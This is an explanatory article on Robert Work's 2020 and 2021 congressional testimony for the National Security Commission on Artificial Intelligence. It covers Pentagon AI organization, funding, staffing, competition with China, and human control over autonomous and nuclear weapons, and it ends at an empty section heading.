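# Robert Work's testimony to Congress on the recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

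## The commission, Robert Work's role and the two hearings

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, testified to subcommittees of the House of Representatives in September 2020 and March 2021 about what the country, and especially the Pentagon, should do about artificial intelligence (AI). He spoke as vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary advisory body that Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the commission, testified with him both times. The commission's recommendations could take effect only if Congress or the Pentagon adopted them, so the commissioners used both hearings to ask for legislation as well as to report on their work.

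### How the commission came about

On 20 March 2018 Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican who then chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on emerging threats, introduced a bill for an independent commission on AI. FedScoop reported that the commission was to review advances in AI and advise the president and Congress on using them in the federal government. Alongside her military reason for the bill, Stefanik gave an economic one, that she wanted the United States to lead the world in developing the technology. Senators Joni Ernst and Catherine Cortez Masto later introduced a counterpart, the *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018).

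Stefanik's bill had eight cosponsors, five Republicans and three Democrats, but it did not advance beyond referrals to committees and subcommittees, the last of which came in May, according to ProPublica's *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018* (2018). She had planned from the start to add its text to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy, as the Washington Examiner's *House lawmaker pitches new AI commission to brief Trump* reported.

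House and Senate negotiators released their agreed version of the fiscal 2019 act on 23 July 2018. It provided for a 15-member commission that would meet until October 2020, according to C4ISRNET's *How Congress wants DoD to tackle AI and machine learning in 2019* (2018). President Trump signed the act on 13 August at Fort Drum, in Stefanik's district. The American Institute of Physics' science policy news service named her as the key lawmaker behind the commission provision and noted her wider interest in defense research.

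Section 1051 of the act set the commission's task. James Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired both later hearings, described it as considering "the methods and means necessary to advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security and defense. He added that Congress had wanted a bipartisan effort covering the whole government. CNAS's *New defense policy a reminder that US is not alone in AI* (2018) pointed out that section 238 of the same act told the secretary of defense to write a strategic plan and coordinate the department's own AI projects.

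Congress placed the commission "in the executive branch" but let legislators appoint 12 of the 15 commissioners; the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the other three. In *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) welcomed the commission but objected on constitutional grounds that legislators' appointees could not sit in the executive branch. He said his administration would treat the commission as an independent entity. Most commissioners owed their seats to the Congress they were advising, which may help explain how warmly its members received them.

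A section in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2500—FY20 National Defense* (2019) proposed extending the commission past its October 2020 end date, and the commission continued working until after its final report of March 2021.

### Who sat on it, and what Work brought

Many of the commissioners came from the technology sector. Schmidt had run Google and spent four years chairing the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon. Andrew Moore had moved from Carnegie Mellon University to Google. Gilman Louie was a venture capitalist and the first chief executive of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm backed by the Central Intelligence Agency. Mignon Clyburn had served nine years on the Federal Communications Commission, and José-Marie Griffiths was a university president from South Dakota.

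The commissioners split the subject into "lines of effort". Moore led the one on research and development, and Griffiths led the one on the government's workforce. Her group interviewed more than 150 specialists. Clyburn worked on workforce and ethics, and Louie worked on protecting American technology, cooperating with other countries and analyzing threats. At the hearings, Work usually took the questions about the Pentagon.

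Before joining the commission, Work was under secretary of the Navy and then, from 2014 to 2017, deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official. In that post he was the main advocate of the Third Offset Strategy, which responded to concern that China and Russia were catching up with American precision-guided weapons. It aimed to restore the advantage with AI and autonomous systems that worked together with people. It was called the third because the United States had twice before tried to offset an opponent's strength with technology, first with nuclear weapons in the 1950s and then with precision weapons and stealth from the 1970s. Work also set up Project Maven, which used machine learning to sort through surveillance video that analysts had been spending hours watching.

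These episodes shaped his testimony. In 2020 he was still using two of the Third Offset's terms, "human-machine collaboration" (machines helping people decide) and "human-machine combat teaming". He also answered as a former deputy secretary. When Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat and former Pentagon official, asked what structural change would get new technology adopted, he replied that he could imagine her putting the question to him in his old office. Work knew better than most what a deputy secretary could and could not force through, but he was not a detached judge. Several of the commission's proposals would have given the deputy secretary more responsibility, so he was in part arguing for strengthening a post he had held.

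Much of the questioning concerned the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The Pentagon founded it in 2018 to get AI applications into use across the armed forces, and initially planned to spend $1.7 billion on it over five years, C4ISRNET reported. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan led Maven and then the JAIC, and *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan* (Shanahan, 2023) describes both as organizations dedicated to fielding AI. Work similarly said in 2021 that the JAIC should concentrate on applications and leave hard research to others. The JAIC reported to the department's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, at the time of the first hearing, but by April 2021 it reported to the deputy secretary, as Work noted in remarks outside Congress transcribed by Rev (2021).

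### From recommendation to law

The 2019 act required the commission to deliver an initial report and an annual one. The commission also chose to publish recommendations every quarter, so lawmakers could use them in the next defense bill without waiting for the final report. The commissioners and their staff also drafted legislative text for congressional offices to start from.

A member of Congress then had to adopt the idea. In 2020 Stefanik and Langevin sponsored 11 amendments to the House version of the fiscal 2021 NDAA, all drawn from the commission's first quarterly memo and most about the AI workforce. The Senate was writing its own version. Negotiators from both chambers meet in conference to merge the two bills, and they can keep, change or drop a provision.

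The conference statement for the fiscal 2019 act, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) published, has examples of most of them. The operative word is "recedes", meaning that a chamber gives up its position:

- The House wanted a study of how the Pentagon could recruit students trained in fields such as AI and machine learning. The Senate had nothing similar, the House receded, and the study disappeared.
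- The House wanted faster hiring of civilians for certain technical and maintenance jobs. Here the Senate receded, and the provision stayed.
- On hiring recent graduates, the Senate receded "with an amendment": the negotiators dropped the House's new hiring power and widened an existing one.
- The House wanted a report on emergency housing for disaster survivors. The negotiators struck it from the bill, but in their explanatory statement they directed the secretary of defense to give the armed services committees a briefing that would cover the subject.

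So a recommendation could survive whole, be weakened, or be reduced to a briefing. Both chambers then vote on the merged text and send it to the president.

An NDAA is binding law, within limits. Congress can use one to create an office, change who reports to whom, order a plan by a certain date or let a department hire people in a new way. It can also authorize spending up to some amount, but the money itself comes through separate appropriations acts, which other committees write, so a fund created in an NDAA may stay empty. Clyburn seemed to have this in mind in 2020 when Langevin asked what Congress had most conspicuously left undone. She pointed to investment, saying "right now I would say budgetary."

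### The hearing of 17 September 2020

The House Armed Services Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities held the first hearing, with Langevin in the chair and Stefanik as the senior Republican. The witnesses were Schmidt, Work, Griffiths and Clyburn. The transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021), records a session of about an hour and forty minutes, held partly by video link because of the pandemic. Stefanik was the only Republican among the seven members who asked questions.

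Work told the subcommittee that the commission had issued an interim report in November 2019 and "over 80 recommendations since", with more to come the next month. Both chambers had versions of the fiscal 2021 NDAA but had not yet settled the differences, so the witnesses could still hope to influence the conference. Work spent the second half of his opening statement on the two bills, covering research funding, the organization of the Defense Department, microelectronics, ethical use and the workforce. Griffiths listed provisions she wanted in the final act. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, asked Work to give her Senate colleagues reasons to accept a House provision on the JAIC.

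Langevin asked which other committees the commission was meeting, since many of its proposals went beyond defense. Schmidt answered that the two armed services committees generally controlled the area. Work added that the commission had also worked closely with the intelligence committees and, on workforce questions, had tried to reach whichever committees oversaw federal employees. Work promised a fuller reply in writing.

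That reply is the most complete account of the commission's lobbying, if that is the word, in either hearing record. Work explained that the fiscal 2019 act had named the armed services, intelligence and commerce committees of both chambers as the commission's overseers. Beyond those, commissioners and staff had approached:

- in both chambers, the committees on appropriations and on the judiciary;
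- in the House, Ways and Means, Oversight and Reform, Science, Homeland Security and Foreign Affairs;
- in the Senate, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Foreign Relations, and Energy and Natural Resources.

The list shows how far the program extended beyond what the armed services committees could enact alone. Work did not say how any of these committees viewed the approach.

### The hearing of 12 March 2021

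By the second hearing, the commission had finished its work, having published its final report at the start of the month. Schmidt presented the report as "751 pages, which you asked us to produce" (The Washington Times (2021) counted 752). The first part dealt with defending the country in an age of AI, and the second with winning a wider technological competition, chiefly against China. One appendix contained draft legislation, which Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, praised as a head start on Congress's own work. Another appendix set out the recommended spending. A classified annex covered what competitors were doing with AI. Work urged members to read it, and at the end of the session he offered them a secret briefing, saying that some of the intelligence had surprised even him.

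Two subcommittees sat jointly this time. Langevin chaired the Armed Services Subcommittee on Cyber, Innovative Technologies, and Information Systems, and Lynch chaired the Subcommittee on National Security of the Committee on Oversight and Reform, one of the committees Work had listed in the autumn. Stefanik and Glenn Grothman of Wisconsin were the senior Republicans. Schmidt, Work and Clyburn returned as witnesses, now in person, and Louie took Griffiths's place. Fifteen members, six of them Republicans, asked questions over two and a half hours, according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

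Langevin said the commission had made over 100 recommendations to Congress, more than 50 of them within the Armed Services Committee's purview. He also credited the commission's first quarterly memo with 13 provisions in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, which had become law since the first hearing. He did not explain how he had counted. His total cannot be compared with Work's earlier figure of 80 to measure growth, because Work was counting everything the commission had published since its interim report, while Langevin was describing the final set.

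Written answers followed this hearing too. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked Work how the Pentagon could protect sensitive technology while cooperating more with allies. Work replied that it had to do both, and recommended narrow export controls on the few "chokepoints" that the United States and its allies control, such as advanced chipmaking equipment. Schmidt and Louie each answered a question from Moulton under their own names.

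Other documents in the two hearing records present the views of the commission as a whole. The four witnesses filed a single joint statement before each hearing, and the replies to Michael Waltz of Florida in 2020 and Stephanie Bice of Oklahoma in 2021 are signed "The Commissioners". Work's spoken testimony is also mostly in the first person plural, but he occasionally distinguished his own views from the commission's. When Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what would happen to the big weapons platforms if AI became central to defense, Work said that the report did not discuss this specifically, then gave his own view.

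These two House hearings are the known occasions on which Work testified for the commission.

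## Work's case for changing how the Pentagon leads, funds and staffs AI

Work's case to the subcommittees was mostly about organization. He thought the armed services were already experimenting with AI, and he welcomed it, but he and the other commissioners worried that a success in one office rarely spread to the rest of the department. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) attributed this to unclear authority, inadequate infrastructure and a slow purchasing system. Several expert panels had already studied those problems but had kept to changes within the Pentagon's existing structures, which the commission wanted to change.

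By March 2021 Work also wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready by 2025", meaning that the foundations for using AI throughout the force would be in place. NSCAI's *The Final Report* set the same goal. The witnesses' written statement, *Joint Written Testimony* (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), also called for new concepts for fighting with AI and a design for a joint warfighting network by that year. Work asked the department to set specific readiness goals by the end of fiscal 2021, about six months away.

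### Direction from the top

In September 2020, according to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, Slotkin, who had seen earlier commissions, told the witnesses that she did not object to their recommendations but could not see how the Pentagon would carry them out, because its incentives worked against new technology. She said the services made their own decisions, with only a "notional kind of signoff" from senior officials. Work agreed. He wanted the services to keep experimenting, but said the department would not change broadly without a strong push from senior leaders. To provide that push, he proposed a steering committee on emerging technology and a higher place in the hierarchy for the JAIC.

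The principal deputy director of national intelligence would lead the committee jointly with two Pentagon officials, the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The three leaders would review what rivals were developing, choose technologies that could solve the military's most pressing problems, and find money for those technologies. They could also redirect existing programs and pay for risky one-off prototypes. In 2021 Work added that the committee's priorities should go into technology annexes to the national defense and intelligence strategies.

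NSCAI modeled the committee on the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, which the Pentagon set up in 2014 and used to pursue the Third Offset Strategy. Holders of the same three posts led the panel, Work among them. The Pentagon dissolved it in 2018, the year after he left. The department and the intelligence agencies could have created a successor themselves, but NSCAI asked Congress to write it into law so that it would survive a change of leadership. The panel's dissolution is a good argument for doing so. The commissioners also claimed that events since 2018 had shown the need for such a committee, but this argument is weaker because they gave no example of a technology that had suffered without one.

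Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) insisted in *Joint Written Testimony* that the steering committee include the intelligence agencies, which the House version of the fiscal 2021 NDAA had left out. They argued that a central purpose of the committee was to connect what analysts knew about emerging technology with what the Pentagon chose to develop.

Work wanted the JAIC's director to report to the secretary of defense, who could delegate the job to the deputy. Dana Deasy, the chief information officer, would keep responsibility for the department's wider digital overhaul, including cloud computing and the data strategy, while the JAIC concentrated on applications. Work considered the move necessary partly to get senior leaders to drive investment in AI when so many other things competed for the budget, according to Defense News' *Panel wants to double federal spending on AI* (2020). The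 commissioners also saw a precedent in the Strategic Capabilities Office, another Pentagon innovation office. They believed that reporting directly to the deputy secretary had given it the support and resources to prove itself.

Houlahan asked why the secretary had not already moved the JAIC, since he could have done so at any time. Work's first answer did little to support his case. He said that the JAIC was hitting its stride, that Deasy was extraordinarily capable, and that the department was rightly happy with its progress. He added that the commission was thinking of dividing the responsibilities "over time", but ended by calling direct supervision from the top the fastest route to transformation. When Houlahan asked which he meant, Work replied, "The sooner you do this, the better."

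The second answer was the commission's actual position, since its March memo had urged the secretary to act immediately. Work, a former deputy secretary, may have said "over time" out of courtesy to people still at the Pentagon. Even so, he never named anything that the JAIC had failed to do because it reported to Deasy. He argued instead that somebody would in future have to decide which AI applications mattered most to the services as a whole. Schmidt said more bluntly that some people had not wanted a JAIC at all and that the secretary of defense had to force it through. By the second hearing, Congress had changed the reporting line, which Work called a strong first step.

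In 2021 he added a proposal for the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (JROC), the senior military body that reviews what capabilities the armed forces need. He wanted the under secretary of defense for research and engineering to become its co-chair and chief science adviser, so that someone who knew what was technically possible would be present when officers decided what to ask for. No member questioned him about it in the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, though the change would have given a civilian official joint charge of a military council, and one might expect the services to resist that.

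Slotkin had asked about incentives, and Work's proposals for a committee and a reporting line did not quite answer her. A stronger deputy secretary can overrule a service, but officers will still build their careers around whatever the service rewards. Clyburn addressed incentives more directly in 2021, when she proposed that officers earn a certification in emerging technology for certain critical posts, modeled on the 1986 law that rewards experience working across the services.

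### A shared platform and the data for it

Work wanted teams across the Pentagon to use a shared computing platform rather than each assemble their own. The JAIC already had the beginnings of one, the Joint Common Foundation, which he thought was a good start. As he described it, developers throughout the department would get a secure cloud, data, trained models, algorithms, powerful computers and a place to build and combine software. The JAIC would supply these and lend out its experts. Although Work favored direction from the top, he did not want the JAIC to become "a central clearinghouse" for everyone else's projects. He acknowledged that the secure cloud, an important piece of the platform, was still missing, telling Langevin "we hope we can get to a secure cloud for the Department".

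In 2020, Stefanik asked Work about data, which developers need to train AI systems. The Pentagon classifies or restricts much of its data, and the companies that work with it worry about their intellectual property. Work answered with a story from Project Maven, the effort to sort surveillance video by machine. He recalled Shanahan telling him that the project could not go ahead because all the training data was classified Secret. Shanahan said Work only had to declassify it, and Work asked what the consequences would be. Work told Stefanik that declassification turned out to be very easy and gave away no secrets. He concluded that the JAIC and the department's new chief data officer should have the authority to declassify data for AI on request.

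The story shows that secrecy can block a project for no good reason. The deputy secretary had to settle the matter himself, which is presumably why Work wanted to give that power to lower-ranking officials. But one batch of video is weak evidence about the rest of the Pentagon's data. Work said the JAIC and the data officer were best placed to judge the risk. However, the JAIC's job was to get AI into use quickly, so it would have had a reason to judge the risk small. Work also didn't address Stefanik's point about companies. Schmidt suggested a broad research exemption with privacy safeguards, but neither man explained how the Pentagon and its contractors should decide who controls their data.

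### Money for research and for prototypes

In March 2020 the commission asked Congress to double non-defense AI research to $2 billion because, as Work told reporters, "that's where we felt we were falling further behind." It wanted more time to study the Pentagon's priorities before proposing a figure for defense AI. For fiscal 2021 the department had requested about $800 million for AI development and another $1.7 billion for autonomy that relied on AI. In 2021 Work called for $8 billion a year for defense AI research and development by 2025.

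The $8 billion is a little over three times the 2021 request, but the comparison is rough because the request figures left out significant AI research in the services' own laboratories and affiliated organizations. Schmidt also later described the $8 billion as money for "core AI", a term he did not define. Work defended the sum as appropriate for a Pentagon research budget that was the largest in its history. That is a reason to think the department could afford $8 billion, but it does not explain why $8 billion was the right amount, and no member asked. The Pentagon's share was the smaller part of the plan. Schmidt told the same hearing that the country should work up to $40 billion a year for defense and civilian AI research together, and the joint statement put the civilian part at $32 billion.

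Work also asked Congress for a dedicated fund to help AI projects cross the "valley of death," the defense term for the gap between a working prototype and a program with its own budget. The under secretary for research and engineering would oversee the fund. Work complained that the department's planning and budgeting process did not suit digital technology or the speed at which AI was developing. Louie added that the Pentagon bought software as if it were hardware, in big systems with occasional large upgrades, even though software is never finished. For office work, logistics and maintenance, Work thought the department should give priority to commercial products. He named no sum for the fund at the hearing, and nobody asked who would keep paying for a project once the fund had brought it into use.

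### Teams at the combatant commands

Work wanted AI development teams alongside mission planners in the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or in a field such as special operations. Most of the people who would use these tools work there. His example was Special Operations Command, which he and Schmidt had visited. Its commander had made AI a personal mission and assembled a team to push it, and Work said this had led to "some remarkable advances" in what special operations forces could do. He wanted similar teams in the Indo-Pacific and European commands.

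He did not describe any of the advances, perhaps because he could not do so in public, so members had to take his word for them. The example is also a weak model because, by Work's account, the commander's enthusiasm made the difference, and Congress cannot provide that as easily as it can fund a team. Schmidt told Welch that he wanted both to make AI a priority at the highest level and to have flexible teams under the control of individual commanders.

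### Older weapons and the jobs that depend on them

In its 2020 memo, the commission expected the Pentagon to fund the defense proposals from its existing total budget, so spending more on AI would mean spending less on something else. The commission did want civilian agencies to get more money.

In 2021 Welch asked, if AI was now central to defense, what would happen to the huge platforms at the heart of American strategy and the jobs they support in many members' districts. Work, speaking for himself, said the world was moving into an era of "systems warfare". He said rivals planned to beat the American military with a better overall system of sensors, communications and weapons, and to use AI and autonomy to make it work faster, so the Pentagon had to stop thinking platform by platform. He suggested having teams from across the department look for the places where AI would help most. One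 team might put machine learning on a sensor so that it passed on only the data people needed and did not clog the network. Another might look for ways to help commanders make decisions.

These are examples of adding AI to what the military already has. Work did not say which platforms might be given up, and he did not mention jobs. Welch raised the subject again with 12 seconds left, saying that defense leaders would need the confidence to change direction. "Amen, sir," Work replied, and said that commanders would adopt AI faster once they trusted the applications. He had been bolder on a call with reporters in April 2020. Defense News reported that he tied the commission's proposals to a broader effort to move the Pentagon away from its focus on large platforms.

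Moulton put the question to Schmidt more sharply in writing. He complained that the Pentagon paid lip service to AI while spending billions on "platforms of the past", and asked whether it could meet its goals without taking money from legacy systems. Schmidt did not say yes or no. He wrote that the commission had named no system for retirement, but that the department should have a permanent process for deciding what to give up. He said the Pentagon should get rid of a platform if equipping it with AI, or making it compatible with systems that have AI, would cost too much or achieve too little.

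Work was also committed to the principle. His joint statement with Schmidt and colleagues called for divesting from systems ill-equipped for AI-enabled warfare. But the test is easy to agree to because nobody has yet applied it to a particular ship or aircraft, and a service that wants to keep a platform can always argue that the upgrade is affordable. Neither Work nor Schmidt had an answer for a member of Congress whose district builds the platform, the part of Welch's question most likely to decide votes.

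### Finding and paying for staff

Griffiths and Clyburn made the wider case about the workforce. Work deferred to them on the details, but in 2020 he ranked the workforce first among the issues Congress still had to address. Griffiths argued that year that organizations that failed to adopt AI almost always did so because they lacked qualified engineers and senior leaders with the right education. Clyburn said in 2021 that the military was losing its experts because they could not spend their careers on digital work. She also argued for a Digital Service Academy, a proposed federal university whose graduates would owe five years of civilian government service.

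Work explained how the staffing plans could meet the 2025 deadline. Stefanik had noted that the academy would need up to seven years to graduate its first class, while the commission wanted an AI-ready military in four. Work replied that the plan drew on three sources of talent: Americans who could not afford a technical education, specialists from abroad, and people already in the Defense Department. For the first group, he pointed to the National Reserve Digital Corps, which he compared to the military's scholarships for student officers. The government would pay for a degree, and the graduate would then owe 38 days a year of advising on where AI could help, with two days a month spent with a unit and two weeks at a military exercise.

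Work expected the quickest gains to come from people already in uniform. Many young service members were great coders, he said, and wanted most of all to join a software team. The department needed to label them in its records so that it could find and assign them. This was why he thought 2025 was possible without the academy's graduates. It is a reasonable answer to Stefanik, though he did not estimate how many such coders there were.

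Work told Rick Larsen, a Washington Democrat, that the military's standard entrance test should have a section on computational thinking, roughly the ability to break a problem into steps that a computer can carry out. He credited the idea to Moore, who had persuaded the commissioners that people without computer science degrees could accomplish a lot if they could think this way. According to Work, Moore believed that one class in seventh grade and another in eleventh would prepare people to go straight onto a combatant command's development team. Work cited no trial of this.

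Houlahan, who had attended college on an Air Force scholarship, asked what the academy would cost and whether expanding scholarships like hers would be cheaper. Schmidt replied that military scholarships and the civilian workforce were separate matters and that the economics of the academy worked. Clyburn recalled a figure of about $50,000 per student. Work drew on the commission's spending appendix, which listed $40 million to start the academy, about $16 million for the reserve corps, and $5 million in each of the next two fiscal years to begin a digital corps inside the Defense Department. He conceded that the commissioners had not calculated the academy's annual cost. Houlahan did not get the cost comparison she had asked for.

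Grothman worried that the government would buy automation and still keep everyone it already employed, so he asked which parts of government could shrink. Work said the question sent shivers down his spine because he had always hated answering it as deputy secretary. He said AI would make back-office work more efficient, so fewer people would be needed to do it, and he expected "some reduction in the overall Federal workforce". Grothman then asked for targets so that Congress would know what cuts to expect by the 2028 budget. Work offered none, and Schmidt advised against setting them. Schmidt suggested that the government instead require a certain share of each year's new hires to have scientific or technical skills.

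## What Work told Congress about China and human control of weapons

In March 2021 Work told the two subcommittees that American forces would lose their technical advantage "within the next decade" if they did not adopt AI faster across all their missions. His plans for the Pentagon depended on this claim. He did not name any weapon or kind of battle in which the advantage would disappear. "The intelligence record, we think, is quite clear," he said, and referred members to the final report's classified annex.

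The public cannot read that annex, so nobody outside government can check this part of his case. In public, the commissioners mostly discussed AI in general. When Mike Rogers of Alabama, the senior Republican on the full Armed Services Committee, asked whether China was leading, Schmidt said the United States was "a little bit ahead but not very much". He thought China was better at financial transactions, electronic commerce and surveillance, while the United States was better at algorithms. Six months earlier, he had said China was within a year or two of the United States.

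A country with a narrow lead in algorithms will not necessarily have the military that uses them better. To support his warning, Work needed evidence that China's armed forces were putting AI into use quickly, and the House Armed Services Committee's transcript contains very little of it. He may well have been right, but members who had not read the annex had to rely on his word.

### A competition of values, and its price

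Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, liked the report's recommendations but said he struggled to explain the threat to people in his district, who understood terrorism and conventional war because they could picture them. Work answered that "a technological competition is a values competition at its core". He said countries would use AI in ways that reflected how they were governed, and pointed to China's surveillance of its population and suppression of minorities.

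This explains why Americans might dislike a world that runs on Chinese technology. It is less clear how an American lead would change what China does at home. According to the House Armed Services Committee's record of a 2020 hearing, Langevin asked how to press other countries to use AI ethically. Schmidt conceded that the surveillance technology was already in China and that he did not know of a technical way to stop its misuse. Work proposed bringing in allies so that democracies would shape the technology together.

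He also gave Kim an economic reason. Citing a consulting firm, "either a McKinsey or a BCG", he said the winner of the AI competition would gain an advantage of $13 trillion to $15 trillion. The lower figure matches the McKinsey Global Institute's *Notes from the AI Frontier* (2018), and the upper one is close to the $15.7 trillion in *Sizing the Prize* (2017), by a different firm, PwC. Both reports estimate what AI could add to world output by 2030, not the winner's share. PwC expected about $7 trillion to go to China, the largest beneficiary, and $3.7 trillion to North America, so even China would get only about half of what Work said the winner would gain.

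The mistake matters because the gains in these studies come from using AI, which many countries can do at once. McKinsey did expect the leading adopters to pull further ahead, so Work is partly right. But countries have much less reason to race for a worldwide gain they would share, even unequally, than for one that only a single country could get.

### Protecting technology while working with allies

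In a written answer to Moulton, Work said the Pentagon had to protect its technology and also cooperate more with allies. He wanted to control chipmaking equipment, including two kinds of photolithography machine, which print the circuits on advanced chips. Schmidt had given the reasoning in 2020, saying that rivals would discover algorithms anyway and could reproduce software, but that parts of the hardware supply chain were very specialized. The policy needs allies from the start because only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced of these machines.

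Work also wanted the United States to screen investment from competitors more tightly, while exempting trusted allies, and to help those allies protect their own technology. He wrote that collective protection would be only as strong as the "weakest link". He also proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition, in which governments could develop ways to train AI without exposing private data and agree on how to share data.

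Work was vaguer about the military, the subject of Moulton's question. He said NATO members were adopting AI at different speeds, which would make it hard for their systems to work together, and he urged the Pentagon to prioritize the problem. He did not say which information the Pentagon should stop withholding from allies, or who should decide.

### Objections to the race and to the people describing it

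Critics thought the commission was helping to create the danger it described. Mary Wareham, then coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Reuters in January 2021 that the commission's focus on matching Chinese and Russian investment would encourage arms races. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh had warned more generally in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that governments that believe they are in a race may cut corners on safety and give up on cooperation, even if the belief is wrong.

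The commissioners could partly answer Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's concern. They wanted talks with Russia and China about nuclear weapons and the risk of AI setting off a crisis, and Schmidt argued at both hearings for keeping Chinese graduate students in American laboratories. The commissioners also thought that if the United States held back, it would leave the technology to governments with fewer scruples. But Schmidt had told the 2020 hearing that the country should "do whatever it takes" to lead in AI, which is close to the attitude Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh feared.

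The second complaint was about who sat on the commission. Its members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Andrew Moore of Google and Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business. Their companies all stood to sell computing to the government. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google researcher, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that the commission's proposed National AI Research Resource, a shared computing pool for academics, would make academics more dependent on the same few companies. Work himself was a director of the missile maker Raytheon.

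Schmidt had said the resource would let more than "the top five companies" innovate. That fairly describes who would use it, but it does not answer Whittaker's question about who would supply it. The commissioners also told Michael Waltz in writing that the government needed industry's help because private investment in AI far exceeded federal research spending. This is a good reason to consult the companies, but a weaker one for having their executives write the recommendations.

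The issue came up only once in front of Work, when Virginia Foxx, a North Carolina Republican, accused Schmidt of being comfortable with monopolies. She was worried about a plan for sharing the radio spectrum used by 5G networks, which she said would benefit Alphabet, Google's parent company. Schmidt answered that he no longer worked there but had "a large stock position", and that Alphabet was not currently benefiting from any 5G activity. He later told another member that winning the global competition would require large companies, a view he may have had good reasons for but which also favored his financial interests.

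The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected to the commission's secrecy and sued for its records in 2019. The commission argued that the open-records and open-meetings laws did not apply to it, but a federal judge ruled that both did.

### "A human making those decisions"

Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked how people would keep control of defense decisions rather than leave them to algorithms alone. Work began by saying that when an older, rule-based system has an accident, engineers can go back through its code and find the cause. With machine learning, he said, "sometimes we won't know exactly why the algorithm chose the action that it did".

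Work then said that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, required weapons with autonomous functions to be "designed and operated to maintain appropriate human judgment over the use of force", and that this was the "end of story". He added that under the department's law of war manual, nobody could transfer responsibility to a machine. He therefore concluded that for decisions over human life there "will always be a human making those decisions".

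Work's paraphrase of the directive was close, but his conclusion went further than its text. The version in force in 2021, which dated from 2012, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. To approve most such weapons, the Pentagon required senior officials to review them before development and again before use. Because the directive allowed the Pentagon to approve these weapons, it did not require a person to approve every strike.

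The difference lies in the word "appropriate." American diplomats told a United Nations expert group in 2018 that the term was flexible and that no single level of judgment suited every situation. The crew of a warship under missile attack, for example, may have only seconds to respond, so an officer switches the defenses to automatic and the system picks which missiles to shoot down. The officer judges when and where to turn the system on but does not choose each target. The 2012 directive exempted defenses like this from the senior review, as long as they did not select people as targets.

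So Work's assurance holds only if "making those decisions" includes the earlier decision to launch a weapon that will find its own targets. Many people would hear a stronger promise. His point about responsibility does not support that stronger promise either, since a commander can be legally responsible for a strike without having chosen who it hit. In the commission's final report, the commissioners were more careful, judging that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war if they were well designed and tested and if a human commander or operator had authorized their use.

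Schmidt had made the larger claim outright in 2020, when he told the subcommittee that Work opposed weapons that "fire without human intervention" and that the military had a "human in the loop" rule for that reason. The directive contained no such rule. Work spoke next and did not correct him. He said only that Schmidt had covered ethics and that he himself would not dwell on it.

In 2021 Gilman Louie showed why such a rule would be hard to keep. Discussing cyberattacks by networks of hijacked computers, he called it "a losing strategy" to have people in the loop, where they approve each response, rather than on the loop, where they supervise a system that acts by itself. He was talking about computer defense, not killing, but the commissioners expected speed to decide battles too, and the same pressure would apply in combat.

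The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 and kept the standard of appropriate human judgment. In July 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update because people still could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. Meanwhile, the department was preparing to use more of them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command that autumn. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a memo two months later set deadlines for establishing it.

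### Nuclear weapons

Work was firmest about nuclear weapons. He told Khanna that the United States should declare that machines would "never ever be given the authority to order a preemptive nuclear strike", and should ask its rivals to agree.

The directive had no separate rule on this. The final report's recommendation was broader than Work's sentence, because it covered retaliation as well as a first strike. The commissioners wanted the United States to affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons", and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. Retaliation is the harder case, because a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a motive to automate its response. Work probably meant the broader version, since he then said that the use of nuclear weapons should be "off the table" for machines.

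The United States later adopted much of this recommendation. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. The commission had also wanted this commitment from Russia, which was not part of the agreement. Congress then stated in the fiscal 2025 NDAA that, as a matter of policy, AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

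That last step is the most secure in 2026, because a new administration can rewrite a posture review. It still allows AI in the warning systems and analysis a president would rely on. A mistake there might do the most harm, and the military is under pressure to adopt AI faster. Trump directed it to do so in June 2026, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

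### Bias in targeting

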